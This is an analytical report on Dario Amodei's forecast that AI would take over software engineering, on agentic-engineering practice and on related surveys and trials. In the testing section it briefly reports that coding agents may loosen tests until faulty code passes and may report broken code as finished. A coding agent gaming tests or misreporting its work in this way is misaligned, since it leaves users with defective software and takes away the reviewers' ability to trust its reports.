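Some of the evidence from 2025 fits the lower part of this range. Faros AI, whose figures on pull requests addyo had cited, also found that teams using AI heavily completed only 21% more tasks. A survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, is harder to reconcile with the lowest estimate, because one developer in five reported that AI saved them at least eight hours a week. That is almost twice the time Microsoft's developers spent on coding. People are not very good at judging such savings, but if these developers were right, AI was probably already helping with other parts of the job.

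Reports from June 2026 also found that much of the gain disappeared before release. LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026) reported that code written rose 741% while releases rose 20%, and *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) describes gains that shrink at each stage from writing code to shipping it.

The calculation proves less than critics sometimes suggest, because it assumes that agents don't reduce the other 28 hours. Amodei disputed that assumption when he said "end to end". If agents also halved those 28 hours, the week in the second example would take 18 hours (14 + 1 + 3), and the engineer could do 2.2 times as much. If agents took over 36 of the 40 hours, the engineer could do ten times as much.

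Amodei himself used the last of these figures in May 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reports him saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to become the whole job and people become about ten times as productive. He named Amdahl's law in the same discussion. The law gives a small gain if agents only write code and a very large one if they do nearly everything else as well, so it supports neither side by itself.

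The other 28 hours could also change for reasons unrelated to an agent's skill. If three people can do the work of ten, they need fewer meetings to coordinate it. But a company that produces far more software has more to secure and repair.

### Amodei's clarification in February

Amodei gave his fullest reply in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, published on 13 February. Patel raised much the same objection as Booch. He pointed out that compilers already write all the instructions a computer runs, so the number of lines AI writes is a poor measure of productivity. Amodei replied, "I actually agree with you on this."

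He said people had repeatedly misunderstood his predictions. When he forecast that AI would write 90% of the code, they thought he meant that companies would need 90% fewer engineers. He then described a series of steps:

1. Models write 90% of the code.
2. Models write all of the code.
3. Models do 90% of engineers' end-to-end tasks, such as compiling programs, setting up computing clusters, testing features and writing memos.
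4. Models do all of the tasks that engineers do today.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

Amodei called the first step "a very weak criterion" and said it had already happened at Anthropic and among many people using its models. Estimates from October 2025 suggest that Anthropic as a whole reached it later than he had predicted. He thought there was a big difference in productivity between the first step and the second. Even after the fourth, engineers would not necessarily be out of work, because they could take on new, higher-level tasks and manage the models. He expected the fifth step to happen but gave no date.

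The Davos forecast of "most, maybe all" corresponds to the third and fourth steps, which answers the charge that Amodei had confused coding with engineering. Outlook Business' *Software Engineering Might be Obsolete Soon, ‘Agentic Engineering’ is the Future* also noted that his remark went further than the usual talk of AI replacing coding. The list also answers the headlines about obsolete engineers, because he put the fall in demand last.

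It gives much less reason to think that models would soon reach the third step. An agent can check its work on most of the tasks Amodei named there by running something, for example to see whether a cluster starts. He did not mention finding out what customers need, choosing between designs that would both work, or taking responsibility for a failure, which his critics considered the hardest tasks to hand over.

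Amodei also defined the job more narrowly than developers did. Patel remarked that Amodei was in some sense a software engineer himself, and that part of his work was writing long memos about his grand vision. Amodei answered that this was part of the company's job and not a software engineer's, although engineers do write design documents. Boris Cherny, however, included talking to customers and deciding what to build next when he explained why Anthropic still needed engineers. A model could therefore meet the forecast by Amodei's definition without doing some of the work that Cherny expected of his colleagues.

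Later in February, Amodei moved closer to his critics' position. He told Nikhil Kamath, co-founder of the Indian stockbroker Zerodha, that AI models would take over coding first and eventually do software engineering as well. But NDTV reported that he thought design, making something useful to users, knowing what the demand is and managing teams of AI models "may still be present". This is much of what Booch and others said would remain. Amodei added that people could still benefit from doing the last 5% of a task when AI did the other 95%.

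He was less reassuring about how long this would last. Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'* summarises another podcast interview, in which he compared engineers with chess players. For a time, a person checking a chess program's moves could beat either a person or a program playing alone, but programs later became so strong that human help was useless. He expected the same in software, after a period that might be "very brief". The comparison suits coding better than the rest of the job, because the rules of chess define winning, while the people responsible for a software project have to decide what counts as success.

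Patel also pressed him on knowledge that employees acquire over months in a job. Amodei said that the model's unfamiliarity with a company's code was not among the main complaints he saw about Claude Code. A model can read in one session a codebase that a new employee might need six months to understand. Patel suggested that programming was unusual because the code serves as a written memory that other jobs lack. Both points seem right, but they answer only about half of the objection from the 22 February essay, because code records what earlier engineers decided but often not why, or what a regulator told them at the time.

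Amodei was vaguer about timing than he had been at Davos. He told Patel that end-to-end coding was probably "one or two years" away, which would move the end of his forecast window from January 2027 to February 2028. He may not have changed his mind, because he also said that he was deliberately making weaker claims than he believed and that "we're already almost there for software engineering".

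He gave a surprisingly modest estimate of the benefit so far, saying that coding models provided "maybe, I don't know, a 15-20%" speed-up overall, up from about 5% six months earlier. He did not define this measure, but it probably covers more than an individual engineer's output, because he was explaining why no AI laboratory had yet pulled far ahead of the others. If it applied to a 40-hour week, the same work would take 33 to 35 hours. That gain is close to the developers' calculations and far below the roughly tenfold productivity he had claimed for Anthropic's teams in October. He expected the gain to keep growing as Anthropic removed the remaining bottlenecks.

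Patel doubted whether people could judge such gains from experience. He cited a 2025 study in which experienced developers, working on code they knew well, believed that AI had made them more productive when their productivity had fallen by about 20%. Amodei replied that the benefit within Anthropic was "really unambiguous" and that the company was under too much commercial pressure to deceive itself. He pointed to the new models it released every few months. Those releases show that Anthropic works quickly, but not how much of its speed comes from Claude. The study tested tools from well before Opus 4.5, so it is weak evidence of what engineers could do with agents in February.

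### Whether Anthropic's engineers are a fair sample

Amodei's evidence at Davos came from his own staff, and several critics thought their experience a poor guide to that of other engineers. The 22 February essay contrasts an Anthropic engineer editing AI-written code for an AI product with an engineer at a financial institution changing fifteen-year-old software under complex regulations. Anthropic's engineers had the newest models, colleagues who built the tools and an employer organised around using them. They still specified what the program should do and caught mistakes in code that looked correct. Booch similarly said that computing is far larger than the web-based systems on which people mostly use agents.

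This is a good reason not to assume Anthropic's experience is typical of the industry. It is a weaker objection to a forecast about capability, because a new capability would appear first where the tools are best. But capability may itself depend on the setting. A model that can maintain a tidy, well-tested, two-year-old codebase may be unable to maintain the bank's, even if the bank is willing to let it try.

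Amodei replied that other companies would follow after a delay. He told Patel that large enterprises were adopting Claude Code much faster than they usually adopt new technology, but many months later than start-ups and individual developers. Their lawyers and security staff have to approve it. Senior managers then have to justify the expense to the people below them and plan how to introduce the tool to perhaps 3,000 developers.

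Patel called this kind of explanation "cope", slang for a comforting excuse. Patel argued that companies hire people all the time, even though hiring is slow and they can't be sure whom they are getting. An AI model can read a company's messages and files in minutes, and every copy of a proven model is equally good. If models could do the work, in Patel's view, companies should find them easier to bring in than people. Amodei maintained that the delays were real, but agreed that AI was not yet a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for the powerful AI he expects.

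Anthropic is a useful case for deciding between them, because few of these delays apply there. Its staff did not have to wait for a sceptical legal department before using Claude Code, yet most of the engineers in the company's own late-2025 study could fully delegate only a small part of their work. Slow adoption can't easily explain that. At the time of the study, at least, Patel correctly suspected that the models themselves still lacked something, even if paperwork also held back banks and drug companies.

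### Commercial motives and Anthropic's hiring

Many people also suspected that AI companies made alarming forecasts because they profited from them. Booch put this mildly, saying that Amodei leads a company that needs to make money and has to speak to its stakeholders. David Stout, the founder and chief executive of the AI company webAI, devoted a Fortune opinion article to the suspicion on 19 February. In *The billion-dollar justification*, Stout (2026) argued that models such as Claude are so expensive to train and run that their makers have to promise to transform the economy completely. In his view, claiming that AI will eliminate half of entry-level jobs might justify billions of dollars of investment in a way that claiming it helps people work 20% faster would not.

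Stout acknowledged that the tools could produce software for people who had never learned to code, but he thought they threatened established software companies more than workers. He noted that AI appeared in only 4.5% of layoff plans in 2025. That figure is relevant to Amodei's forecast about jobs but not to what a model could do by January 2027.

Stout had a commercial interest too. He ended by recommending that people and organisations control their own AI rather than rely on AI concentrated in "distant systems", and webAI sells AI that its users control. Amodei's behaviour also does not fully fit the theory. Six days before Stout's article appeared, Amodei had publicly estimated the current speed-up at 15% to 20%, very close to the kind of figure that Stout said would not impress investors.

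Amodei was also cautious about spending. Patel asked why Anthropic was not buying far more computing power if it expected Nobel-level AI within a year or two. Amodei answered that revenue might arrive years after the technology, and that Anthropic would go bankrupt if he bought on the assumption of tenfold annual growth and was wrong by a single year. This suggests that he took slow adoption seriously when Anthropic's own money was at stake. It is less clear evidence about his confidence in the technology, since caution about revenue would be sensible whether or not he was confident.

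By May, commentators were asking about Amodei's motives for sounding reassuring rather than alarmed. He had begun to talk about the Jevons paradox and people doing the remaining 10% of a job. Lichtenberg suggested that new evidence might have changed Amodei's mind, or that warning of mass unemployment might have become too politically damaging while Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. A theory about his motives that can explain both his alarm and his reassurance doesn't help much in deciding whether either is justified.

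Stout also argued that the chief executives who predicted the end of software engineering were "still hiring thousands of engineers". He did not say how many Anthropic was hiring, but in February ITPro's *Claude Code creator Boris Cherny says software engineers are more important* listed 24 open posts there in product engineering and design and 26 for software engineers in infrastructure. The "thousands" therefore probably refers to several companies together, or to hiring over a longer period. Quartz reported, from one tracker's count, that Anthropic's openings for software engineers were rising at an accelerating rate.

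A user on X had already asked Cherny why Anthropic needed engineers at all if Claude wrote the code. Mike Krieger, the head of Anthropic Labs, had just said that Claude wrote effectively all of it for most of the company's products. Cherny listed the work that remained and told another user that "Dario is talking about what's next". This is a fair answer, because a forecast about January 2027 doesn't imply that a company can do without engineers in February 2026.

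Anthropic evidently did not expect the fifth step in Amodei's list within a year, since a company that expected to need 90% fewer engineers by then would have little reason to recruit dozens of permanent staff. It could still have expected the third step. If each engineer could direct agents that did most of the work, hiring another might be worth more to a fast-growing company than before. Cherny seems to have thought similarly. He called great engineers "more important than ever", yet Munis (2026), in *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*, reported on 24 February that Cherny thought the job title "software engineer" could be gone by the end of the year.

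## February: what "agentic engineering" meant and how it is done

By late February, when Boris Cherny was predicting the end of the job title "software engineer", developers were settling on a new name for the work. "Agentic engineering" means professional software development in which coding agents write the code and a person directs them, checks the result and takes responsibility for it. Andrej Karpathy favoured the term in a post on X on 4 February, though others had used it for months. Later accounts of the method are fairly specific about which parts of the job engineers handed to agents and which they kept. Amodei's forecast would come true only if models took over most of the parts that engineers kept.

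### From vibe coding to agentic engineering

Karpathy had also named vibe coding, the looser practice that came before agentic engineering. According to Communications of the ACM, he described it on X in February 2025 as "a new kind of coding" in which the programmer gives in to the vibes and forgets about the code. If the program fails, a vibe coder pastes the error message back into the AI tool and tries again. Karpathy's post came about three weeks before the first release of Claude Code.

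People soon used "vibe coding" for almost any programming with AI, including careful work by professionals. In *Vibe engineering* (7 October 2025), Willison proposed calling the careful kind "vibe engineering", meaning work by experienced engineers who use AI to go faster but remain accountable for the software. He admitted that the name was probably stupid, but his earlier attempts to popularise "AI-assisted programming" had failed. Addy Osmani, in *Agentic Engineering* (2026), thought "vibe" sounded too casual. He imagined a chief technology officer's face on hearing that someone was "vibe engineering" the company's payment system.

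In February 2026, Karpathy looked back on a year of vibe coding in a post that gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026) reproduces in full. He wrote that models had been weak enough in early 2025 that people mostly used vibe coding for fun, and that "it almost worked". He said programming through agents was now "increasingly becoming a default workflow for professionals", with more oversight and scrutiny. Many people had tried to find a better name for this way of working, and his current favourite was "agentic engineering".

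Karpathy's post dates from 4 February, though sources disagree. gu-log's copy and the one embedded in TeamDay's *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* (2026) both carry that date, and Osmani's essay from the same day discusses the suggestion as something Karpathy had made that week. tianpan.co's *Karpathy Says Vibe Coding Is Passe at Its One-Year Anniversary* puts the post on 8 February. An online archive lists Business Insider's *The guy who coined 'vibe-coding' says the next big thing* (2026) under 8 February too, so the mistake may have come from the date of a news report. tianpan.co also credits Karpathy with a claim that agents now complete more than 20 actions before they need a person. That claim is not in the post, and Karpathy did not declare vibe coding obsolete.

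Karpathy was responding to people who had marked the anniversary by sharing his old post, and he did not mention Amodei, Anthropic or the Davos forecast. He ended by predicting that 2026 would probably bring better models and better agents built around them, but he gave no date by which they would do an engineer's whole job. Outlook Business itself connected the new term with the end of software engineering, by putting both in one headline.

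Gutowska's IBM explainer, *What is agentic engineering?* (2026), credits Karpathy with coining the term. Karpathy never claimed this, and others had used the term more than seven months before his post. On 12 June 2025 Nathan Sobo of Zed, which makes a code editor, announced a fortnightly series of talks called "Agentic Engineering", with Osmani among the first speakers. That August the developer Peter Steinberger published a reading list for "agentic engineers" on his site, steipete. In October he wrote an essay on "the no-bs Way of Agentic Engineering", and an extract in Conffab's *Just Talk To It* quotes him as saying that agentic engineering wrote "pretty much 100%" of his code. Willison (2025) recommended the essay on 14 October, a week after proposing his own term. On 23 February 2026 he conceded that "agentic engineering" seemed to be winning and, in *Writing about Agentic Engineering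 Patterns* (2026), announced a guide to the practice.

### What the two words mean

Karpathy chose "agentic" because a professional is now "not writing the code directly 99% of the time" and instead directs and oversees agents that do. The figure is a loose estimate of how often a person writes code, so tianpan.co was wrong to conclude from it that developers write about 1% of the code. It was also well above the 80% Karpathy gave in January for his own use of agents.

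In *What is agentic engineering?*, Willison defines an agent as software that runs "tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The software sends the model a goal and a list of tools, such as one for reading files. The model selects a tool, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model selects the next step. A coding agent's essential tool is the one that runs code. Without it, the model can write a program, but a person has to check whether it works.

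Karpathy uses "engineering" to mean that directing agents takes expertise, which people can learn and improve. The aim is to gain speed without accepting worse software. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* (Dubach, 2026) summarises a similar distinction he made later in the year in an interview with the investment firm Sequoia. Vibe coding lets more people make software, while agentic engineering preserves the quality expected of professionals.

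Gutowska describes agents as a tool "rather than the force building the entire codebase end-to-end". Amodei had used nearly the same phrase for what he thought models would soon do. Nine days after Karpathy's post, he gave Dwarkesh Patel a list of steps. An engineer who uses agents as Gutowska describes would be at the step where models write nearly all of the code but the engineer still does many of the tasks around it.

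### The method, step by step

Osmani and Willison describe much the same way of working, and Gutowska sets out a similar one in seven steps. Adding password reset to a web application illustrates the process, though the details here are invented. A customer who has forgotten a password enters an email address and receives a link for choosing a new password. Programmers have built this feature many times, so a model's training data should include many examples of it.

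The engineer begins with a written specification. Osmani writes in *Agentic Engineering Glossary* that it should cover what to build, how to judge whether it is finished, unusual cases, and constraints. For password reset, the engineer might require that each link contain a long random code, work only once and expire after 30 minutes. The page should also give the same reply whether or not an address belongs to a customer, so that a stranger cannot use it to find out who has an account. An agent can turn these requirements into a plan, which the engineer corrects before the agent writes any code. The main danger is that nobody writes down a requirement, because the agent is likely to guess and carry on, as Karpathy had complained in January.

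Not everyone works from a specification. Steinberger had abandoned the practice by October 2025, and the title of his essay, *Just Talk To It*, suggests that he preferred talking to the agent. A conversation may well be enough for a small feature, though it leaves colleagues with less to check the result against.

Next, the engineer chooses the architecture and divides the work into tasks small enough to check. One agent might create the database table that records each request for a link, while others write the email and build the page for choosing a new password. The agents can suggest a division, but someone has to decide which tasks depend on others and which can run at the same time. If the work is divided poorly, each part may pass its own tests but not work with the others. For example, the email might contain links that the password page can't read. Agents can also overwrite one another's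 changes, as they did while building Carlini's compiler.

Each agent then needs enough information for its task and limits that keep its mistakes small. The engineer gives it the relevant files, a document describing the project's conventions, and a test copy of the application with no real customers in it. The agent returns the changed files and usually a summary. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long session it may lose track of an earlier decision and contradict it. It may also call functions that don't exist. Correcting the model does not teach it anything lasting, so Willison recommends that engineers add what they learn to the agent's instructions and tools.

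Tests allow the agent to work alone for longer. In *First run the tests*, Willison says he starts work on an existing project by telling the agent to run its tests. This makes the agent find out how to run them, gives it a rough idea of the project's size and makes it more likely to test its own changes. For new code, *Red/green TDD* recommends that the agent write the tests first and confirm that they fail (the "red" stage), because a test that passes before the feature exists can't show that the feature works. The agent then writes the feature and keeps trying until the tests pass (the "green" stage).

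Osmani considers testing the biggest difference between agentic engineering and vibe coding, because an agent without tests will report that broken code is finished. Tests don't fully solve this problem. Willison compares agents to "weird digital interns" who will cheat if they get the chance, and an agent might, for example, loosen a test until faulty code passes. He therefore also has agents try out the software. Elezea's *Agentic manual testing* (2026) passes on his advice that when an agent finds a fault this way, it should write a failing test for it before fixing it, so that the fault can't return unnoticed.

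The engineer then reads the change. In February Osmani wanted engineers to review an agent's code as rigorously as a colleague's, and to keep out any module they could not explain. Zed advised even more suspicion, treating the code as if it came from an outside contributor who does not know the team's standards. The agent can answer questions and make corrections, but its explanations need checking too. Willison, in *Anti-patterns*, warns that agents write convincing descriptions of their pull requests. He asks engineers to keep each request small and include evidence that they have tried the change. He also asks them never to send colleagues code they have not reviewed themselves, because those colleagues could have prompted an agent on their own.

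Review is the hardest part of the method to keep up with, because agents produce code faster than people can read it. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), published on 9 March, reported that code output per engineer at the company had grown 200% in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. Customers said that many pull requests were only skimmed. In response, Anthropic had begun to sell a product in which a team of agents reviews each pull request. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* similarly lists verification, review and security as the Claude Code team's current bottlenecks.

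By October Osmani's position had moved far from the February rule about modules that nobody can explain. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Osmani, Morgan Westlee Lunt and Qing Wang wrote that on the Claude Code team, Claude had reviewed and fixed most changes at least once before anyone asked a person to look. They described whether a human had read the code as an "imprecise proxy" for what could go wrong.

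Once the engineer approves the change, the team merges it into the shared codebase. Automated checks run all the tests again on the combined code, because two changes that work separately can fail together. For example, a colleague might have changed that morning how the application stores passwords. Willison recommends releasing to a private preview copy before customers see anything, and keeping a good version history so the team can undo mistakes. Agents are also good at searching that history for the change that introduced a bug.

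After release, somebody has to monitor the live system. The engineer decides which signs of trouble matter, such as emails that never arrive or a sudden rise in reset requests. An agent can search the records and propose a repair, which then goes through the same tests and review. But monitoring catches only problems that look unusual. If a thief used a flaw in the reset page to take over an account, the application might record the same events as when a customer resets a forgotten password.

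### A passing test on insecure code

Such a flaw can survive a full set of passing tests. Suppose the agent builds the page for choosing a new password, and the form on it sends back the code from the link, the customer's email address and the new password. The application then does the following:

1. It looks up the reset request that matches the code.
2. It shows an error if there is no such request, if the request has expired or if someone has already used it.
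3. It finds the account that matches the email address in the form.
4. It changes that account's password and marks the request as used.

The agent writes its tests first, as instructed. In one of them, a customer called Asha asks for a link, follows it, sets a new password and logs in with it. The others check that the page shows an error for a made-up, expired or used code. All the tests fail before the page exists and pass afterwards, so the agent reports that the task is complete.

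Anyone with an account can now steal Asha's if they know her email address. The attacker requests a link for their own account, receives a code, and submits it with Asha's address in place of their own. The application accepts the code because it is real, recent and unused, then finds Asha's account and changes its password to one the attacker chose.

The tests missed this because they always paired genuine codes with the right customer's address. Watching them fail first proved that they depended on the new page, but it could not reveal an attack that none of them included. Letting the agent run longer would not have helped, since it had already met its goal. Having it also try the page as an ordinary customer would not have exposed the flaw either, because everything would have worked.

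A reviewer can catch the flaw at step 3 by asking where the email address comes from. It comes from the customer's browser, and people can change anything their browser sends. The application should take the account from the stored reset request and ignore the address in the form. Before allowing that repair, the reviewer asks the agent for a test that submits one customer's code with another customer's address and checks that the second customer's password is unchanged. The test fails on the existing code, passes after the repair and stays in the test suite.

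The original specification required links to be random, temporary and usable once. It omitted the rule that a link may change only the account it was issued for, probably because this seemed too obvious to write down. If the engineer had included it, the agent could have tested for it from the start. A second agent reviewing the code might also have spotted the flaw, since it is a well-known type of mistake. A reviewing agent would have more trouble catching violations of one company's unwritten rules.

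In the Sequoia interview, Karpathy gave a related example from his own experience. Dubach reports that an agent had matched accounts by email address, with no permanent user ID to connect them. Code like this can work in every demonstration but fail when someone uses two addresses.

### Why the method favours senior engineers

Osmani argued that agentic engineering especially helps senior engineers. They understand system design, security and performance, so they can tell quickly whether an agent's code is good. In the password example, an engineer who has seen an account takeover before would look for the flaw, while a beginner would see a working page and passing tests. According to Osmani, many experienced engineers were getting two or even five times as much done without a loss of quality. He gives no measurements for this in the essay, and he calls for better ways to find out whether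 such workflows produce reliable software or just produce software faster.

Willison similarly thinks that AI tools amplify existing expertise. In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast*, he said that using agents well took all of his 25 years of experience. He could run four at once on different problems, but was "wiped out" by about 11 in the morning. If that is typical, an engineer's attention will limit how much agents can add, however many a company pays for. Both men write guides to this kind of work, so they have some interest in finding that expertise matters more than ever. But the study of GitHub developers in Science also found that only experienced programmers gained measurably from AI.

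Osmani was more worried about juniors. A beginner who relies on agents can release features without learning why the code is built that way, and may end up able to prompt but not to debug. Osmani called this "skill atrophy", a term that better fits Karpathy, who had noticed his ability to write code by hand declining. A beginner's problem is never acquiring the skill. Senior engineers learned to recognise bad code largely by writing and repairing it, and agents now do much of that work.

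### A trial of AI help and learning

A week before Osmani's essay, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had published a randomised trial of this problem, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. It tested whether developers learned less about an unfamiliar programming tool when AI helped them use it. Shen and Tamkin did the work through an Anthropic fellowship programme for AI safety research, according to DevClass (2026). The trial is relevant to safety because people with weaker skills will find it harder to supervise capable AI.

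The 52 participants were mostly junior software engineers. All had used the programming language Python at least weekly for more than a year, and none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several operations at once. After a ten-minute warm-up, they had up to 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Half worked without AI, and the other half could use a sidebar AI assistant that had access to their code and would write the correct answer if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, mainly on debugging, reading code and understanding the concepts. They knew about the quiz in advance, but the researchers had encouraged them to work as fast as possible.

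The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary, although a chart on the same page shows about 65% for the second group. Anthropic describes the result as "17% lower", but the gap is 17 percentage points, so the AI group's average was about a quarter lower. The difference was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for a study of learning. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap of at least this size only about once in 100 such trials. The AI group finished in roughly 23 minutes, compared with 25 for the other group, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

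The time saving was small partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Participants without AI made more errors, including errors about how Trio works, and had to fix them themselves. The researchers suspect that this taught them to debug. The gap between the groups was widest on the debugging questions. That is a concern for agentic engineering, because much of a reviewer's work is finding out why plausible code is wrong.

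Using AI did not always go with a low score. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants' screens and identified six ways of using the assistant:

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
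| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with a few questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it to debug or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The people who had the assistant write everything were the fastest, but they learned little. Those who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer and did about as well on the quiz as the group without AI. This suggests that a junior engineer could use AI without giving up much learning, but the groups are tiny, and the highest score comes from two people. Participants also chose their own approach, and those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or capable to begin with, so Anthropic does not claim that their approach caused the better scores. It still recommends that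 managers make sure engineers keep learning on the job, and points to learning modes in Claude Code and ChatGPT that explain more.

The trial supports Osmani's concern about juniors better than the claim about seniors, since it did not compare the two. It also tested only a chat assistant. A coding agent that plans the work, writes the code and corrects its own errors would probably leave a beginner even less to practise on. Participants took the quiz within minutes of the task, so it can't show whether the gap would persist after months of using Trio at work. They were also learning something new, whereas Anthropic's earlier finding that AI can cut the time for some tasks by 80% came from work for which people already had the skills, so both results may be right.

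The finding is somewhat more credible because a company selling coding tools would not have hoped for it. But the longer-term effect was still unknown in May, when *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) examined the evidence. Controlled studies can measure what people learn, but only on a small scale, while AI companies' usage data cover far more people but don't show whether they are learning. The trials done by then suggested that the effect depends less on the technology than on how much of the thinking people hand over to it.

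## Late February: had supervising agents become the professional default?

On 4 February, Karpathy wrote that programming through agents was "increasingly becoming" a default for professionals. By the end of the month, some publications were reporting that it already was. Surveys from the first half of 2026 support a more limited claim. Most respondents used AI in some form and somewhat more than a third used agents every day, but only a minority had agents write nearly all of their code.

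### The New Stack, Fortune and Bloomberg

On 26 February The New Stack, a news site for software developers, presented agentic engineering as the new norm. People at four organisations agreed: Arcjet, which sells security tools to developers; Resolve AI, which makes agents that look after live software; Bonterra, which makes software for charities; and the research firm Futurum. The New Stack disclosed that its owner invests in Resolve AI, Bonterra and OpenAI, which sells a coding agent. Four organisations are too few to establish what is normal in a profession of many millions, though these people may well have described their own work accurately.

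Gene Kim, who co-wrote the 2025 book *Vibe Coding*, doubted the new name. The article also included warnings about technical debt, the extra work that hasty code creates for later maintainers, and "cognitive" debt, which builds up when a team no longer understands its own software. The OpenAI researcher roon had predicted something similar in January.

Two days earlier, Fortune had warned in a more alarming headline that software engineers could "go extinct this year". The prediction was Boris Cherny's, but his own words were milder. As Munis reported, he told Lenny's Podcast that by the end of the year "the title software engineer is going to start to go away" and that "builder" would replace it. Everyone on his team already wrote code, including the product manager and a colleague in finance. If other companies did the same, more people would do some of an engineer's work, under a different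 title.

Cherny also said he still checked Claude's code, because nobody could yet be "totally hands-off" with a program that many people run. He thought engineers still had to understand the underlying principles, but that "in a year or two, it's not going to matter". That prediction is bolder than the one about job titles. Osmani's and Willison's methods both depended on the expertise that Cherny expected to become unnecessary.

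Around the same time, Bloomberg reported a "productivity panic" in the technology industry. *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (Nolan, 2026) described a blog post by the veteran engineer Steve Yegge, who had been falling asleep suddenly after long sessions with coding agents and whose colleagues were considering nap pods for the office. The Pragmatic Engineer reported that companies such as Meta and Uber were tracking engineers' token use and factoring it into performance reviews. Engineers at such companies have a reason to run agents whether or not they help, so usage figures partly measure what employers demand.

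### What Spotify's co-chief executive said

Spotify provided a widely repeated example from outside the AI industry. On a 10 February investor call, an analyst asked how agentic coding was changing the speed of product development. According to Complete Music Update's *Spotify Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), co-chief executive Gustav Söderström answered that his most senior engineers, "the best developers we had", said they "haven't written a single line of code since December". He said they only generated code and supervised it. Like Karpathy, he thought the tools had crossed a threshold in December, and he mentioned Opus 4.5 as one cause.

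Söderström also described Honk, an internal system that uses Claude Code. An engineer on the bus can message Claude to request a bug fix or a new feature in the iPhone app. Claude sends back a version of the app to try, and if the engineer likes it, they can merge the change into the live product before reaching the office.

For small changes, this comes fairly close to the end-to-end work in Amodei's forecast. The engineer still chooses the task and judges the result. But in Söderström's example, the engineer tries out the app and may not read the code, so a flaw like the one in the password-reset page could go unnoticed.

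News reports broadened Söderström's claim. PPC Land, a marketing news site, wrote that the engineers relied on the system for "all development work" and that developers now managed "the entire coding process" from their phones during the morning commute. Nolan wrote that Spotify had used these workflows to ship more than 50 new features in 2025. Söderström had given that figure as the company's total for the year, and he dated the change to December, when most of the year had passed.

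He was also repeating what a select group had told him, and he was speaking to investors who were nervous about AI. One analyst pointed out that Spotify's shares had fallen by about a third in three months. But Spotify does not sell a coding agent, so his account is better evidence than Cherny's or roon's of how far the practice had spread. He also said that with "productivity on tap", a company needs very good plans to keep its agents busy. This supports the developers who had told Amodei that deciding what to build was the harder part of the job.

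Nolan reported that developers at leading technology companies had largely stopped writing code line by line. Many were discussing an essay by Matt Shumer, the chief executive of OthersideAI. He described telling a model what to build and walking away while it wrote tens of thousands of lines of code, opened the application and tested it. Gary Marcus, a New York University professor, called the essay "weaponized hype" and noted that Shumer gave no data for the claim that AI can write complex applications without errors. Shumer's approach is also closer to vibe coding than to the supervised work Karpathy had in mind.

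### What the surveys measured

Writers used "default" to describe quite different levels of AI use. In the IBM explainer on agentic engineering, Gutowska called generative AI a default part of software development and cited a 2025 survey in which 84% of developers used AI tools or intended to. That figure includes people who occasionally ask a chatbot a question, and some who had not started using AI tools. Daily use of agents is a stricter standard, and having agents write most of the code is stricter still.

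| Survey | When | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pragmatic Engineer | January to February 2026 | 906 readers of the newsletter | "How often do you use AI tools for software engineering?" | 95% at least weekly |
| Stack Overflow | Late April 2026 | 1,100 developers and other professionals | "Are you using AI agents in your work (development or otherwise)?" | 37% daily; 59% at all |
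| State of Web Dev AI | 2026 | 7,258 web developers | "What proportion of the code you produce is AI-generated?" | 54% on average |
| JetBrains | May to July 2026 | More than 15,000 professional developers | Percentage of last month's code for work that was "fully generated by AI agents" | 47% on average; about 22% of developers above 80% |

Only the newsletter's survey took place while people were making the claim. Gergely Orosz's *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* reports that 55% of respondents regularly used agents, though "regularly" could mean every hour or every other week. Three-quarters said they used AI for at least half of their engineering work. But the question was how much of software engineering people "use AI tools for", so someone who consults a chatbot during every task could truthfully answer 100%.

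These readers were also an unusual group. The median respondent had 11 to 15 years of experience, most lived in Europe or the United States, and more than a third worked in leadership or other jobs outside engineering. *Developers love Claude Code, but Microsoft's reach gives Copilot the enterprise edge* (Sawers, 2026) advises treating the results as a snapshot of the newsletter's audience, who tend to work at technology companies.

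Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), which has the most direct figures on daily use, reports that 37% of respondents used agents every day in April, up from 14% in the company's 2025 survey. Among full-stack developers, who work on both an application's interface and the systems behind it, the figure was 40%. So two months after The New Stack's article, daily use of agents was common but still limited to a minority of respondents.

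The comparison with 2025 is inexact. The share of people who used neither agents nor any other AI tool also rose, from 14% to 21%, which is hard to explain unless the two samples differed. Stack Overflow compared its large annual survey with a quick poll of 1,100 people. Anyone can take part in the annual survey, which the company promotes mainly to its own audience, as Our World in Data notes. Agent use still very likely increased, since the samples would have to differ enormously to account for the whole rise.

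Stack Overflow's respondents mostly kept their agents under supervision. About 63% rarely or never let an agent run entirely by itself, 60% required approval before agents changed a system, and about 69% used a single agent rather than several. *State of Agentic Coders* (Burk, 2026) found a similar pattern among 199 respondents between January and March. The largest group wrote prompts, reviewed the code and made targeted fixes, and most respondents did not run teams of agents. Respondents also named social media as their biggest source of pressure, so some may have felt behind when they were fairly typical.

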